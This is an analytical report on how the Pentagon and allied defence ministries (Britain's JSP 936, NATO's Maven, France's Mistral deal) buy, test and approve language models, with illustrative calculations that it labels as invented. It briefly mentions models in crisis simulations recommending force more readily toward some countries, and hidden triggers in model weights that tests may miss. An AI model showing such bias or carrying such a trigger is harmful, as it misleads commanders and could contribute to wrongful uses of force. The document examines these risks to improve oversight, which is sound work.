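The public record of what those months established also covers security but not the quality of the tool's answers. ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, is accredited for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, according to Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*. The department has published no comparable result about its answers, such as an error rate on staff work. It may have tested them privately, but an officer deciding whether to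 rely on the tool can't see any results.

Users choose the model for each task. Oliverio reports that a defense official recommended Gemini for search and ChatGPT for work with more text. Vincent reports that the department expects people to use ChatGPT for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration. Employees can also build custom tools for repeated jobs such as travel forms, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work whom Vincent cites. Neither Oliverio nor Vincent suggests that anyone has to approve these tools. That is fine for travel forms, because the finance office will reject a bad one, but it is a problem when a sergeant builds a tool to count broken trucks and the brigade starts to rely on the total.

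### What suppliers must disclose

The White House budget office has the most detailed rules on what a supplier must tell a federal buyer. They are in Vought's memo M-26-04 of December 11, 2025, which carries out President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The memo applies two principles to every language model agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that state uncertainty where the evidence is weak, and "ideological neutrality" forbids slanting answers toward a dogma.

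To check this, agencies must request four things from every supplier and may request more if the planned use calls for it. The table shows how much each item would help a military unit.

| Disclosure | What a unit can learn from it | What the unit still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy (required) | Which uses the supplier forbids | Whether the model is any good at the permitted ones |
| Model, system or data card (required) | How the developer trained the model, its known risks and its benchmark scores | How the finished system handles the unit's own reports |
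| User resources, such as tutorials (required) | How to train staff | How many errors trained staff still miss |
| Feedback channel (required) | Where to report a biased answer | Errors that no user notices |
| Evaluations of bias and accuracy (optional) | How the model handles ambiguous questions, sometimes in several languages | How it does under military conditions |
| Changes by a third party (optional) | Which filters, instructions or fine-tuning the integrator added | What those changes did to the answers |

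The optional items are more useful to a defense buyer than the required ones. They include the standing instructions for cases where reliable information is missing, and any training done outside the United States. A supplier that had to disclose such training would have trouble hiding a Chinese base model. But under the memo, agencies are to limit extra requests to what bears on the two principles and avoid demanding sensitive data such as the weights, so a buyer who wants test results on military tasks has to ask for them on other grounds. A footnote makes this easier by letting agencies use the disclosures to compare offers more broadly, provided they state this in the solicitation.

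Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a legal commentary, notes that the guidance only requires information and doesn't prohibit the purchase of any model. A supplier can still lose the contract later, because agencies are supposed to make the disclosure requirements a condition of payment and to end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. Suppliers therefore face a clear penalty if their model is politically slanted, but they face one for a model that miscounts trucks only if the buyer has written an error limit into the contract.

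The rules don't apply to national security systems, a legal category covering systems used for intelligence, the command of forces, weapons and similar work. Vought encourages agencies to apply them there anyway where practicable, but the supplier of a targeting aid may not have to provide a model card, even though the supplier of a payroll chatbot must. For the exempt systems, the memo refers to other policies, including Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI. The 2022 plan may no longer have the same authority, however, because Hegseth's strategy ordered CDAO to align existing AI guidance with the strategy's priorities.

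Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) followed on May 8, about two months late. The Pentagon's templates are dated October 20, more than seven months after the deadline, although the Pentagon may have given its staff other instructions before then. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

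*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the three templates. The office that wants the model uses the first to choose which disclosures to require. The second is standard solicitation text listing the documents suppliers must send, and the third is text for the contract. John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, wrote that compliance with the White House rules is mandatory but that offices may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

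The first template is close to a record of approval, because a specific office has to write down a decision about a specific purchase. A program office could add lines for the task, the test results and the name of the person who accepted those results. Nothing in Harper's account suggests that the Pentagon requires these lines.

### Testing "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

The first principle requires, among other things, that models "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Armed forces should welcome this requirement, and it is easy to test. A tester can write 100 questions that the available documents answer and 100 that they don't, then count wrong answers in the first group and invented answers in the second. Both counts are necessary because a model that always expresses uncertainty would get a perfect score on the second group.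 A program office that took this principle seriously would have tested the convoy tool on roads that nobody had inspected.

Truthfulness is harder to test when the answer isn't known yet, as with a forecast that an enemy will attack within a month. Testers can ask the model for probabilities and compare them with what happens. If about 70% of the events it rated 70% likely come true, and the same holds at other probabilities, the model expresses its uncertainty accurately. This test takes many forecasts and a long time.

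Testers can check a model's neutrality with pairs of prompts that differ only in the party or politician they mention, a method the White House memo gives as an example. Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs, and in 20 of them the model refuses one version but answers the other. If the refused version concerns a Democrat 15 times and a Republican five times, the model probably treats the two parties differently, since 20 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only 4% of the time.

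But a test of this kind can't determine when a difference in treatment is wrong. If one of two politicians has made a false claim, a truthful model should treat their claims differently, and the two principles conflict. The rule also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments". An agency can't establish intent by prompting a model; it would need the developer's training records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, and three allied organizations call the principles "ill-defined" and have asked the agency that manages civilian purchasing to drop them from its standard contract terms (EPIC (2026)). Their criticism is right about neutrality but too harsh on the part about admitting uncertainty.

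A model could also pass every neutrality test and still have a bias that matters in a war. Some of the models in the crisis simulations recommended force more readily to some countries than to others. This bias isn't a partisan judgment as the White House order uses the term, and pairs of prompts about American politicians would never reveal it. Vought concedes in his memo that neutrality hardly matters for some tools, such as one that summarizes cyberattacks for a security team.

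### What the auditors found

Auditors have asked the Pentagon for years to issue guidance on how its offices should buy AI. In 2023, GAO compared the department's practice with advice from 13 private companies and found no department-wide guidance on buying AI. It recommended that CDAO make such guidance a priority and that the Army, Navy and Air Force write their own. The Pentagon agreed with all four recommendations.

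GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Rethinks Adopting Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance* reports that Margaret Palmieri, then CDAO's deputy chief, said work on the department-wide guidance was not far along and she wasn't sure the department needed it. She worried about centralizing too much in an organization so large and varied. That is a reasonable objection to detailed procedures, but a weaker one to a short common rule requiring somebody to state the task and test the model on it.

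The Pentagon inspector general's November 2024 *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found that the office (CDAO) was also overdue in writing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. The delay left CDAO's role unclear and caused confusion with the department's chief information office.

In a report of October 14, 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier AI recommendations, probably including those of 2023. It also told CDAO to define who does what in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI, and how often the forum should meet. A week later, the Pentagon issued its templates on truth-seeking and neutrality. These are department-wide guidance on buying AI, as GAO had wanted, but they cover only a small part of what a buyer needs to know.

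The responsible-AI office is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions in February 2026. GAO describes the office's job as building trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while removing policy barriers. Three people can't do much to help with 378 uses beyond writing guidance.

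GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected projects can't show how common these gaps are, but a team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system almost certainly has no plan for acting on the results.

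GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, a separate review of 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies, recommended that each agency require its officials to collect and share lessons from these purchases. All four agencies agreed. A record of which contract terms failed would take little effort to keep and would save the next buyer a lot of trouble.

### Three services, three sets of evidence

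Without common rules, the services buy AI in different ways. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, compares them. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, considers the Navy perhaps the most advanced in adopting AI, but writes that its tools and methods were designed for ships and don't transfer easily. The Air Force has the most careful method for defining a problem before buying anything, but it is in an informal guidebook that program offices can ignore. The Army usually buys AI as part of a vehicle or other platform, so separate offices may develop similar tools that don't work together. A system authorized for the Army's office network also needs a new assessment before soldiers can use it in the field.

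Courtney writes that security authorizations in all three services routinely take three to six months or longer, which makes the 30-day target impossible to meet. Courtney gives no data for this range, but the wait for ChatGPT is consistent with it. The Barrier Removal Board can speed up one case at a time, after someone complains. Courtney would prefer a permanent process that is fast by default.

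The services also differ in the evidence they require. The Pentagon's testing manual for AI requires evaluators to use data independent of the contractor's training data, but each service decides how large a sample must be, which statistical methods are acceptable and which attacks to try. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified a program that predicts failures in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers don't have to accept the Air Force's results, or even read them, so the program has to be tested again from scratch.

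Some of that repetition is useful, because the error rate may well differ between a ship's engine room and an aircraft. Repeating the parts that don't depend on the setting, such as the check for hidden instructions, is wasteful. Courtney also points out that the manual doesn't require adversarial testing as a formal stage. A system could therefore pass its operational tests and still be easy to attack.

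Courtney proposes a joint board with three levels of certification:

| Level | Systems | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, summaries, office automation | Automated security scans and benchmarks, within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence aids, logistics, maintenance | A 15-day review that builds on another service's certification |
| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | A full, structured argument for safety, under joint authority |

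This is a sensible start, and 72 hours is short enough that staff would have little reason to go around the process. The weakness is that the proposal assigns levels by type of product. A summary tool belongs in level 1 only until a targeting analyst cites one of its sentences, and a 72-hour scan would not detect that use. The board's certificate would have to name the permitted use and lapse when the use changed. Courtney would also make the head of CDAO, who already has a target for speed, chairman of the board. One good proposal in the paper would return authority to the services if the board missed its own deadlines during its first 18 months.

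### Fielding first or approving first

Hegseth's strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A defender of that view can point out that waiting causes mistakes too. Suppose a command produces 10,000 summaries a day, its current model gets 5% of them wrong, and a new model would get 3% wrong. Each day of delay would mean 200 extra wrong summaries, or 30,000 over five months.

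The calculation is right, but testers have to measure the new model's error rate on this command's reports to know that it is 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 3%, they need about 1,500 varied summaries from each model. At three minutes per summary, four people could check all 3,000 in a week, so the measurement doesn't take five months. Most of the delay in the ChatGPT case seems to have come from security work and other preparations, so cutting the test of the answers would have saved little time.

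Real users do find problems that no tester imagined, which is a second argument for speed and the reason for operational tests. But the department learns from a release only if somebody measures the results, and if everyone gets the new model on the same day, there is no comparison group. The Pentagon could give a new model to 20 units, leave 20 similar ones on the old model for two weeks, and have reviewers check random samples from both groups. The department would learn far more this way than from a general release, and the process would be nearly as fast.

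The choice also depends on how long a flaw would go unnoticed and how much harm it would do in that time. Let *q* be the chance that the system has a serious flaw that a test would find. If it does, fielding it first causes harm *h* per day for the *t* days until someone notices. If it doesn't, testing first gives up a benefit *b* per day for the *d* days that the test takes. Testing first is better if

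*q* × *h* × *t* > (1 − *q*) × *b* × *d*

A drafting tool might have a 10% chance of a serious flaw that would waste 20 hours of staff time a day. If people would notice the flaw within ten days, the expected loss from fielding the tool before testing it is at most 20 hours. If the tool would save 100 hours a day without the flaw, a 30-day test would give up an expected 2,700 hours, so the office should field it immediately.

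Suppose a targeting aid has the same 10% chance of a flaw, which would cause one wrongful strike every ten days and go unnoticed for 100 days. Fielding it before testing would cause one wrongful strike on average. Running the same 30-day test first would lose an expected 27 days of faster targeting. In peacetime, the commander should obviously wait. Under heavy attack, 27 days of slower targeting might lead to more deaths than the strike, and a commander could responsibly field the aid first. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to know, particularly *t*. But an official who has to estimate them will at least notice that the two tools are different, while an official following a single rule that "speed wins" would not have to.

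The case for shortening tests is stronger if military AI is a race in which China will not wait for American testers, as supporters of speed also argue, because each day of delay then does more harm. But that doesn't mean an untested model helps to win. Soldiers who have been misled by a tool once may stop using it, and then nothing has been gained by fielding it quickly. The Pentagon has long recognized this in its own policy. GAO notes that the department's responsible-AI approach was meant to speed up adoption by giving people grounds for trust.

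The 30-day target could be kept if it were a deadline for deciding on a model rather than deploying it. An office that has prepared for a change of supplier might need only about four weeks to switch models. Under the revised target, a named official would have to accept or reject each new model for each serious use within 30 days, based on test results that others could read. The Barrier Removal Board could use its monthly meeting to review late tests and find out what the testers lacked.

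## Requirements of allied defense ministries

Since November 2024, Britain has required a risk rating for every military use of AI, and riskier uses need approval from more senior officials. Other allies have adopted principles and bought language models, but it is harder to find out how the principles affect the purchases. Five questions help compare the allies' requirements: whether the buyer must state a use, who tests the system, who approves it, who is responsible for changes to it, and whether the supplier may limit how the military uses it.

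### Britain's JSP 936

The British rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). This directive to the ministry's own staff uses "must" for duties and "should" for good practice. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026, but no newer version appears to be public. The ministry's ethics advisers discussed an updated policy document in December 2025, according to *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), so a revision may be coming.

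JSP 936 applies to language models in personnel systems and to AI that supports military decisions, such as a tool that proposes courses of action. It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk, and leaves users to check that output. The exclusion reduces paperwork, but a weekly summary written with an excluded tool could later be used in a target nomination.

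For everything inside it, the ministry has to rate each use by the likelihood and impact of harm.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its top civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency concerned, which may delegate the decision |

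The rating describes the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. For a targeting aid, the main safeguard is usually a human reviewer. If the team expects reviewers to find 90% of the mistakes and hurried reviewers find only 30%, seven times as many mistakes get through as it expected, and the official who approved the system may have been too junior. The team should therefore measure how many mistakes its reviewers find before it rates the risk.

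JSP 936 also requires that if a system behaves outside its acceptable bounds, the unit stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Section 1533 has no such requirement.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires each of its services and agencies to appoint a responsible AI senior officer. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organizations that had done so by October 2025. These officers make sure that a suitable person has accepted each risk, but they don't test or certify systems. The official in charge of a project handles most risks and escalates the serious ones. Each organization's board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement on AI ethics, with evidence that auditors can check.

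The rules on testing are demanding. A project must define the conditions in which the AI will operate, set performance targets for them and test the AI at the limits of those conditions. It must also show that the AI behaves safely when it receives input it wasn't designed for. If the AI replaces a person or an older program, the team has to consider whether the old performance targets still apply. For machine learning, the directive calls for a separate team to verify the model on data its developers haven't used.

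The directive sets no error rates or sample sizes. That is reasonable for a document that covers both payroll and autonomous weapons, but it means one project could satisfy the directive with 50 trials and another with 3,000.

### How JSP 936 treats bought-in models

Britain's Ministry of Defence must have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds. If the supplier can't provide enough evidence, the ministry's own team may have to produce it. A supplier that builds on another company's software must explain why this doesn't weaken confidence in the product. If the AI comes from abroad, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, even if Britain will train it further.

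The ministry must document the provenance of all data used to train and test the AI, including third-party data. Read literally, this requirement would exclude nearly all commercial language models, because no leading developer can trace every page its model was trained on.

The ministry does use commercial language models. In *Defence Equipment and Support*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Pollard (2025) confirmed that the agency that buys military equipment uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service where appropriate, and described all such use as assured under the ministry's AI policy. The answer doesn't explain how the agency dealt with provenance. The agency may have relied on a rule in JSP 936 that lets a team depart from a requirement it can't meet, provided the team assesses and manages the added risk. That rule is sensible for unusual cases, but if every commercial language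 model needs the same exception, the ministry should study the problem once and tell its teams what evidence to accept instead.

The directive requires the official who owns the risk to have enough information about a model's known errors and weaknesses before anyone reuses or retrains it. After an update, testers must check old behavior as well as new. The directive advises, but does not require, that the contract settle who owns the data, models and tests. It has no rule on whether a supplier may limit military use. The nearest provision advises the ministry to assess whether foreign export controls would affect its freedom to operate, maintain, modify and upgrade the AI.

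The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for project teams, with templates and a map of who should provide which evidence. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the handbook, a model card alone isn't enough, and suppliers should also expect to document the whole system and its setting. In November 2025, the centre and Advai, a British company, began a pilot called the AI Model Arena. The arena compares models on the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security, according to Goussac and Boulanin (2026) in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In March 2026, the Pentagon asked companies for something similar. Like other common benchmarks, the arena is mainly useful for making a shortlist.

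The ministry admits that it can't yet meet all of its own rules. A cover note to JSP 936 calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", and *Laying the Groundwork* describes its implementation as "at a formative stage". In their statements, the responsible officers all named a shortage of qualified people as the biggest challenge. Some organizations also reported a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms". Without consistent terms, a supplier could sell the same model to the Army and the Navy and promise each different evidence.

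### NATO and Palantir's Maven

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to any kind of AI. When the British defense ministry published JSP 936, a NATO board was developing a certification standard to make the principles more concrete, and the ministry planned to use that standard in its own rules. It is unclear whether the board has finished.

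On March 25, 2025, NATO's communications agency (NCIA) completed the purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations (*NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). DefenseScoop reported that the system's AI applications include large language models, and that NATO took only six months to go from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system.

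Six months could be enough time for a serious test, particularly of a product that American forces already used. But there is no clear public account of the tests NATO ran, the errors it was willing to accept or the language models it received. The identity of the models matters because an integrator can replace the model inside its product without changing what users see.

Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, told Janes (2026) in March that NATO was installing Maven in all its operational headquarters. Brunssum in the Netherlands was already using it, and Norfolk was due to start in April or May. Staff at these headquarters come from many countries, which makes responsibility harder to assign. A British officer who relies on Maven arguably needs assurance under JSP 936 that it meets British policy, while a colleague from another country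 may work under different rules. NATO could avoid this problem by publishing, at least to its members, a single approval for each use that names the official who gave it.

NATO's exercises would also be a good place to test the system. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) describes how the center, which directs the alliance's largest exercises, trained selected staff in August 2025 to bring Maven into them. An exercise could double as an operational test because its directors know what really happened in the scenario. They could plant false reports, count how many reach a commander's briefing, and run the same event with a staff that doesn't have the software. Training people to use Maven in exercises is useful, but it doesn't provide these measurements.

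### France and Mistral

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces chose a domestic supplier, the Paris company Mistral AI, and gave it a three-year framework agreement on December 16, 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026). The agreement built on a protocol that the ministry's defense AI agency, AMIAD, had signed with Mistral earlier in 2025, as the ministry announced at the time. AMIAD also oversees the framework agreement.

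The agreement is open to the armed forces and to public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's mapmakers, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). These organizations do very different work, so the agreement doesn't show that a model is fit for any of it. A framework agreement normally sets general terms for later orders, and each order could state a task, a test and an acceptable error rate. It is unclear whether AMIAD requires this.

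Marchandon reported for Reuters that Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models for the ministry. This makes responsibility easier to assign than in many American purchases, because Mistral can't blame an integrator for the result.

### Other allies

The Australian Department of Defence's department-wide policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), covers AI throughout its life, which would include its purchase and later changes. Japan has national principles for military AI, according to Goussac and Boulanin. Canada and Germany share NATO's principles as members of the alliance. However, a principle such as "reliability" is too general to settle a purchase, because someone still has to decide, for example, who tests a translation tool and how many mistakes are acceptable.

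The New Zealand Ministry of Defence has one of the strictest rules. Staff need a deputy secretary's approval to put permitted information into a generative AI tool, and again to use its output in their work. They may not use the tools on standard military devices, and they must check facts themselves. Unlike most others, the rule specifies who must approve, and it may suit a small ministry that is only experimenting. It would be unworkable on a larger scale if every prompt needed its own approval. With 1,000 prompts a day, two approvals per prompt and one minute per approval, deputy secretaries would spend about 33 hours a day on them.

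The table compares the British directive with the two large purchases. A dash means that there is no clear public evidence.

| Question | Britain (JSP 936) | NATO (Maven) | France (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the buyer state a use? | Yes, with a risk rating | A requirement exists, but its content is – | The framework covers many uses; the rule for each order is – |
| Who tests? | The project and its supplier, with separate verification for machine learning | – | – |
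| Who approves? | Officials whose rank depends on the risk | – | AMIAD oversees the agreement; approval of each use is – |
| Who answers for changes? | The risk owner must understand the model before reuse, and the project must retest it | Palantir delivers the system; legal responsibility is – | Mistral does the fine-tuning; legal responsibility is – |
| May the supplier limit use? | No rule | – | – |

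### When an ally loses an American model

In July 2026, shortly after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days, Saran concluded in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) that Britain could not rely on its allies for this technology.

Suppose an allied army receives 2,000 intelligence reports a day, of which 20 are relevant. An American model in a commercial cloud finds 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the irrelevant ones, so analysts have about 59 reports to read. That takes about three hours at three minutes each. If the US government then forbids the supplier to serve foreign customers, the supplier has to obey, whatever it promised in the contract.

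The army has ten analyst hours a day, enough to read 200 reports. Without a model, analysts would pick those reports at random and find about two of the 20 they need. A weaker model on the army's own servers would find 17 and wrongly flag 6% of the irrelevant reports. Analysts could read all the flagged reports in almost seven hours. The next table shows how many relevant reports the army would miss in a year with one 19-day interruption.

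| What the army has | Missed on a normal day | Missed on a day without the American model | Missed in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model only | 1 | 18 | 688 |
| Its own weaker model only | 3 | 3 | 1,095 |
| American model, with its own as a backup | 1 | 3 | 403 |

With these invented numbers, an army that used only its own model would miss more reports than one that relied on the American model and accepted the interruption. Using only its own model would be better if the army expected to lose the American one for more than about 43 days a year. Keeping a backup works best in either case, as long as the army has tested it before an interruption.

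The calculation's main weakness is that it gives every day equal weight. Washington is most likely to restrict a model when the two governments disagree, perhaps over a war that the ally is fighting. One missed warning at such a time could do more harm than hundreds of missed reports in a quiet period.

The army's remaining options after the order depend on what it had bought. JSP 936's advice on export controls mentions the freedom to operate, maintain, modify and upgrade AI, and an ally can lose some of these freedoms and keep the others.

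| What the ally bought | Keep using it | Change it | Get the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model in the supplier's cloud | No | No | No |
| Copy of a closed American model on the ally's servers | Technically yes, but the order or the license may forbid it | Rarely, because the license usually forbids it | No |
| American open-weight model, already downloaded | Yes, in most cases | Yes | Perhaps not |
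| National model on national servers | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the company and its supply of chips last |

A supplier could also change its terms without any order from Washington. An ally can fix the terms at signing, as the Pentagon can, but it shouldn't copy the Pentagon's wording. OpenAI's American contract bars intentional surveillance of Americans, so the same clause in a British contract would protect Americans rather than Britons. "Any lawful use" is also ambiguous, because the law differs between allies. For example, Britain, unlike the United States, has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions. JSP 936 commits Britain's defense ministry to apply British law to AI that it uses abroad. A contract should therefore specify whose law decides what is lawful and whose citizens its limits protect.

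### The case for national models

The best argument for running a national model on a ministry's own servers is that no foreign supplier reads the prompts and no foreign government can withdraw the model. American investigators with a warrant can require an American cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad, so an ally can't rule out this access just by choosing where the servers are.

Inspection is a weaker argument than it seems because, even if a ministry holds the weights, its engineers can't read them as they would read ordinary software, and their tests may miss a hidden trigger. Records of the training data would help more, and a domestic developer might show them to officials with security clearances. That would bring the ministry closer to meeting a rule like Britain's on provenance. Open weights alone don't provide these records, since developers often publish a model without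 its training data.

A ministry that chooses a national model gives up some capability, because the strongest models are American. The difference matters little for summarizing routine messages, but a lot for finding a rare report in an unusual dialect, unless the national model had better training in that dialect. The ministry must also run, secure and eventually replace the model itself. A domestic company can also run out of money or find a foreign buyer.

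The third cost, testing, gets less attention. Thousands of companies and several government institutes look for faults in a leading American model, while a model built for one ministry has few other users to find its mistakes. Britain's responsible officers already report having too few qualified people, and those people would have to test the national model as well as the foreign ones. A ministry that can't properly test an American model can't test its own either. NATO members could share some of this work, for example by attacking the same open-weight model together and exchanging the results. Each member would still have to test the model on its own reports and in its own language.

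In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Tinline (2026) argues that Britain can develop AI without giving up either its autonomy or its American alliance. The government seems to take a similar view in its first contracts under a new £180 million program. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (December 2, 2026) announced £3.1 million for Arondite, a British company whose software will let the armed forces switch between suppliers' models without replacing the underlying systems. Another £2 million goes to Doubleword, which will give the government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months. These sums are far too small to train a leading model, but they could help the government stop relying on one.

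Arondite's work supports a military taskforce on rapid AI delivery. According to *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the taskforce's aims include combining intelligence from many sources and automating parts of planning. Mistakes here can contribute to a wrong decision to use force, so swapping models quickly is also risky. The software may take only minutes to connect to a different model, but JSP 936 then requires the unit to show that the new model performs well enough. The £3.1 million will buy much more independence if the units using the software also have the money and staff to keep two or three models tested.

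### Whether the rules have changed any purchase

There is no clear public case of a ministry rejecting a language model, delaying it or demanding changes to it because of one of these documents. Goussac and Boulanin reviewed public documents, interviewed officials and held a workshop for their study, which the Canadian and Dutch defense ministries funded. They concluded that how states apply their commitments on responsible AI when they buy AI systems "remains difficult to establish". They also found that Britain's 2024 procurement reform, which aims to deliver digital projects within three years, doesn't explain how those commitments apply.

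The strongest evidence that these requirements have an effect comes from the British ministry itself. *Laying the Groundwork* reports that JSP 936 led several organizations to update their internal policies and helped suppliers understand what the ministry wants. Both would be improvements, but the report names no purchase that changed as a result, and the ministry had an interest in describing progress.

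Other evidence suggests that people can cite the directive without following it closely. SSRO, the public body that regulates prices in British defense contracts awarded without competition, says its use of Copilot aligns with JSP 936. It sensibly keeps the tool away from highly classified material, but it lists the ministry's ethical principles as fairness, accountability, transparency and reliability. The directive's five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The two lists overlap in meaning, and the directive may not cover Copilot, but someone who had worked through its requirements would probably have used its names for the principles.

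JSP 936 also requires a clear label on documents and images made with the help of AI. The directive itself discloses that AI helped to write its cover page and foreword. But Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported in November from a freedom of information request that the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to check what the AI produced. Without that record, the ministry would struggle to find every document affected by a faulty model, even if staff label each one as the rule requires.

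Outsiders can't easily check how the UK Ministry of Defence rates risk. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory, describes the ministry's risk assessment toolkit as unavailable to the public, though this may have changed. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026) summarizes a study by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including how to judge whether the evidence for a system is adequate. They reviewed the directive's text, so their study doesn't show how often real projects run into these problems.

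Ukraine, a partner of these countries but not a NATO member, may come closest to having a rule that controls purchases. Its military units can buy directly from a state-run online market with more than 1,000 products, including AI tools for intelligence. According to Goussac and Boulanin, products reportedly must pass a legal and ethical review before they are listed, but few details of the review are public. Ukraine's government has ruled out regulating military AI for now because it fears rules would slow the army down.

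The British rules may have had an effect despite the lack of known cases. A supplier that couldn't provide the required evidence may never have made an offer, and a ministry has little reason to announce that it turned a product down. One published approval would reveal more than another set of principles. It could omit secret details and still give the task, the risk rating, the rank of the approving official, the numbers of trials and errors, and any changes the supplier had to make before the ministry accepted the model.
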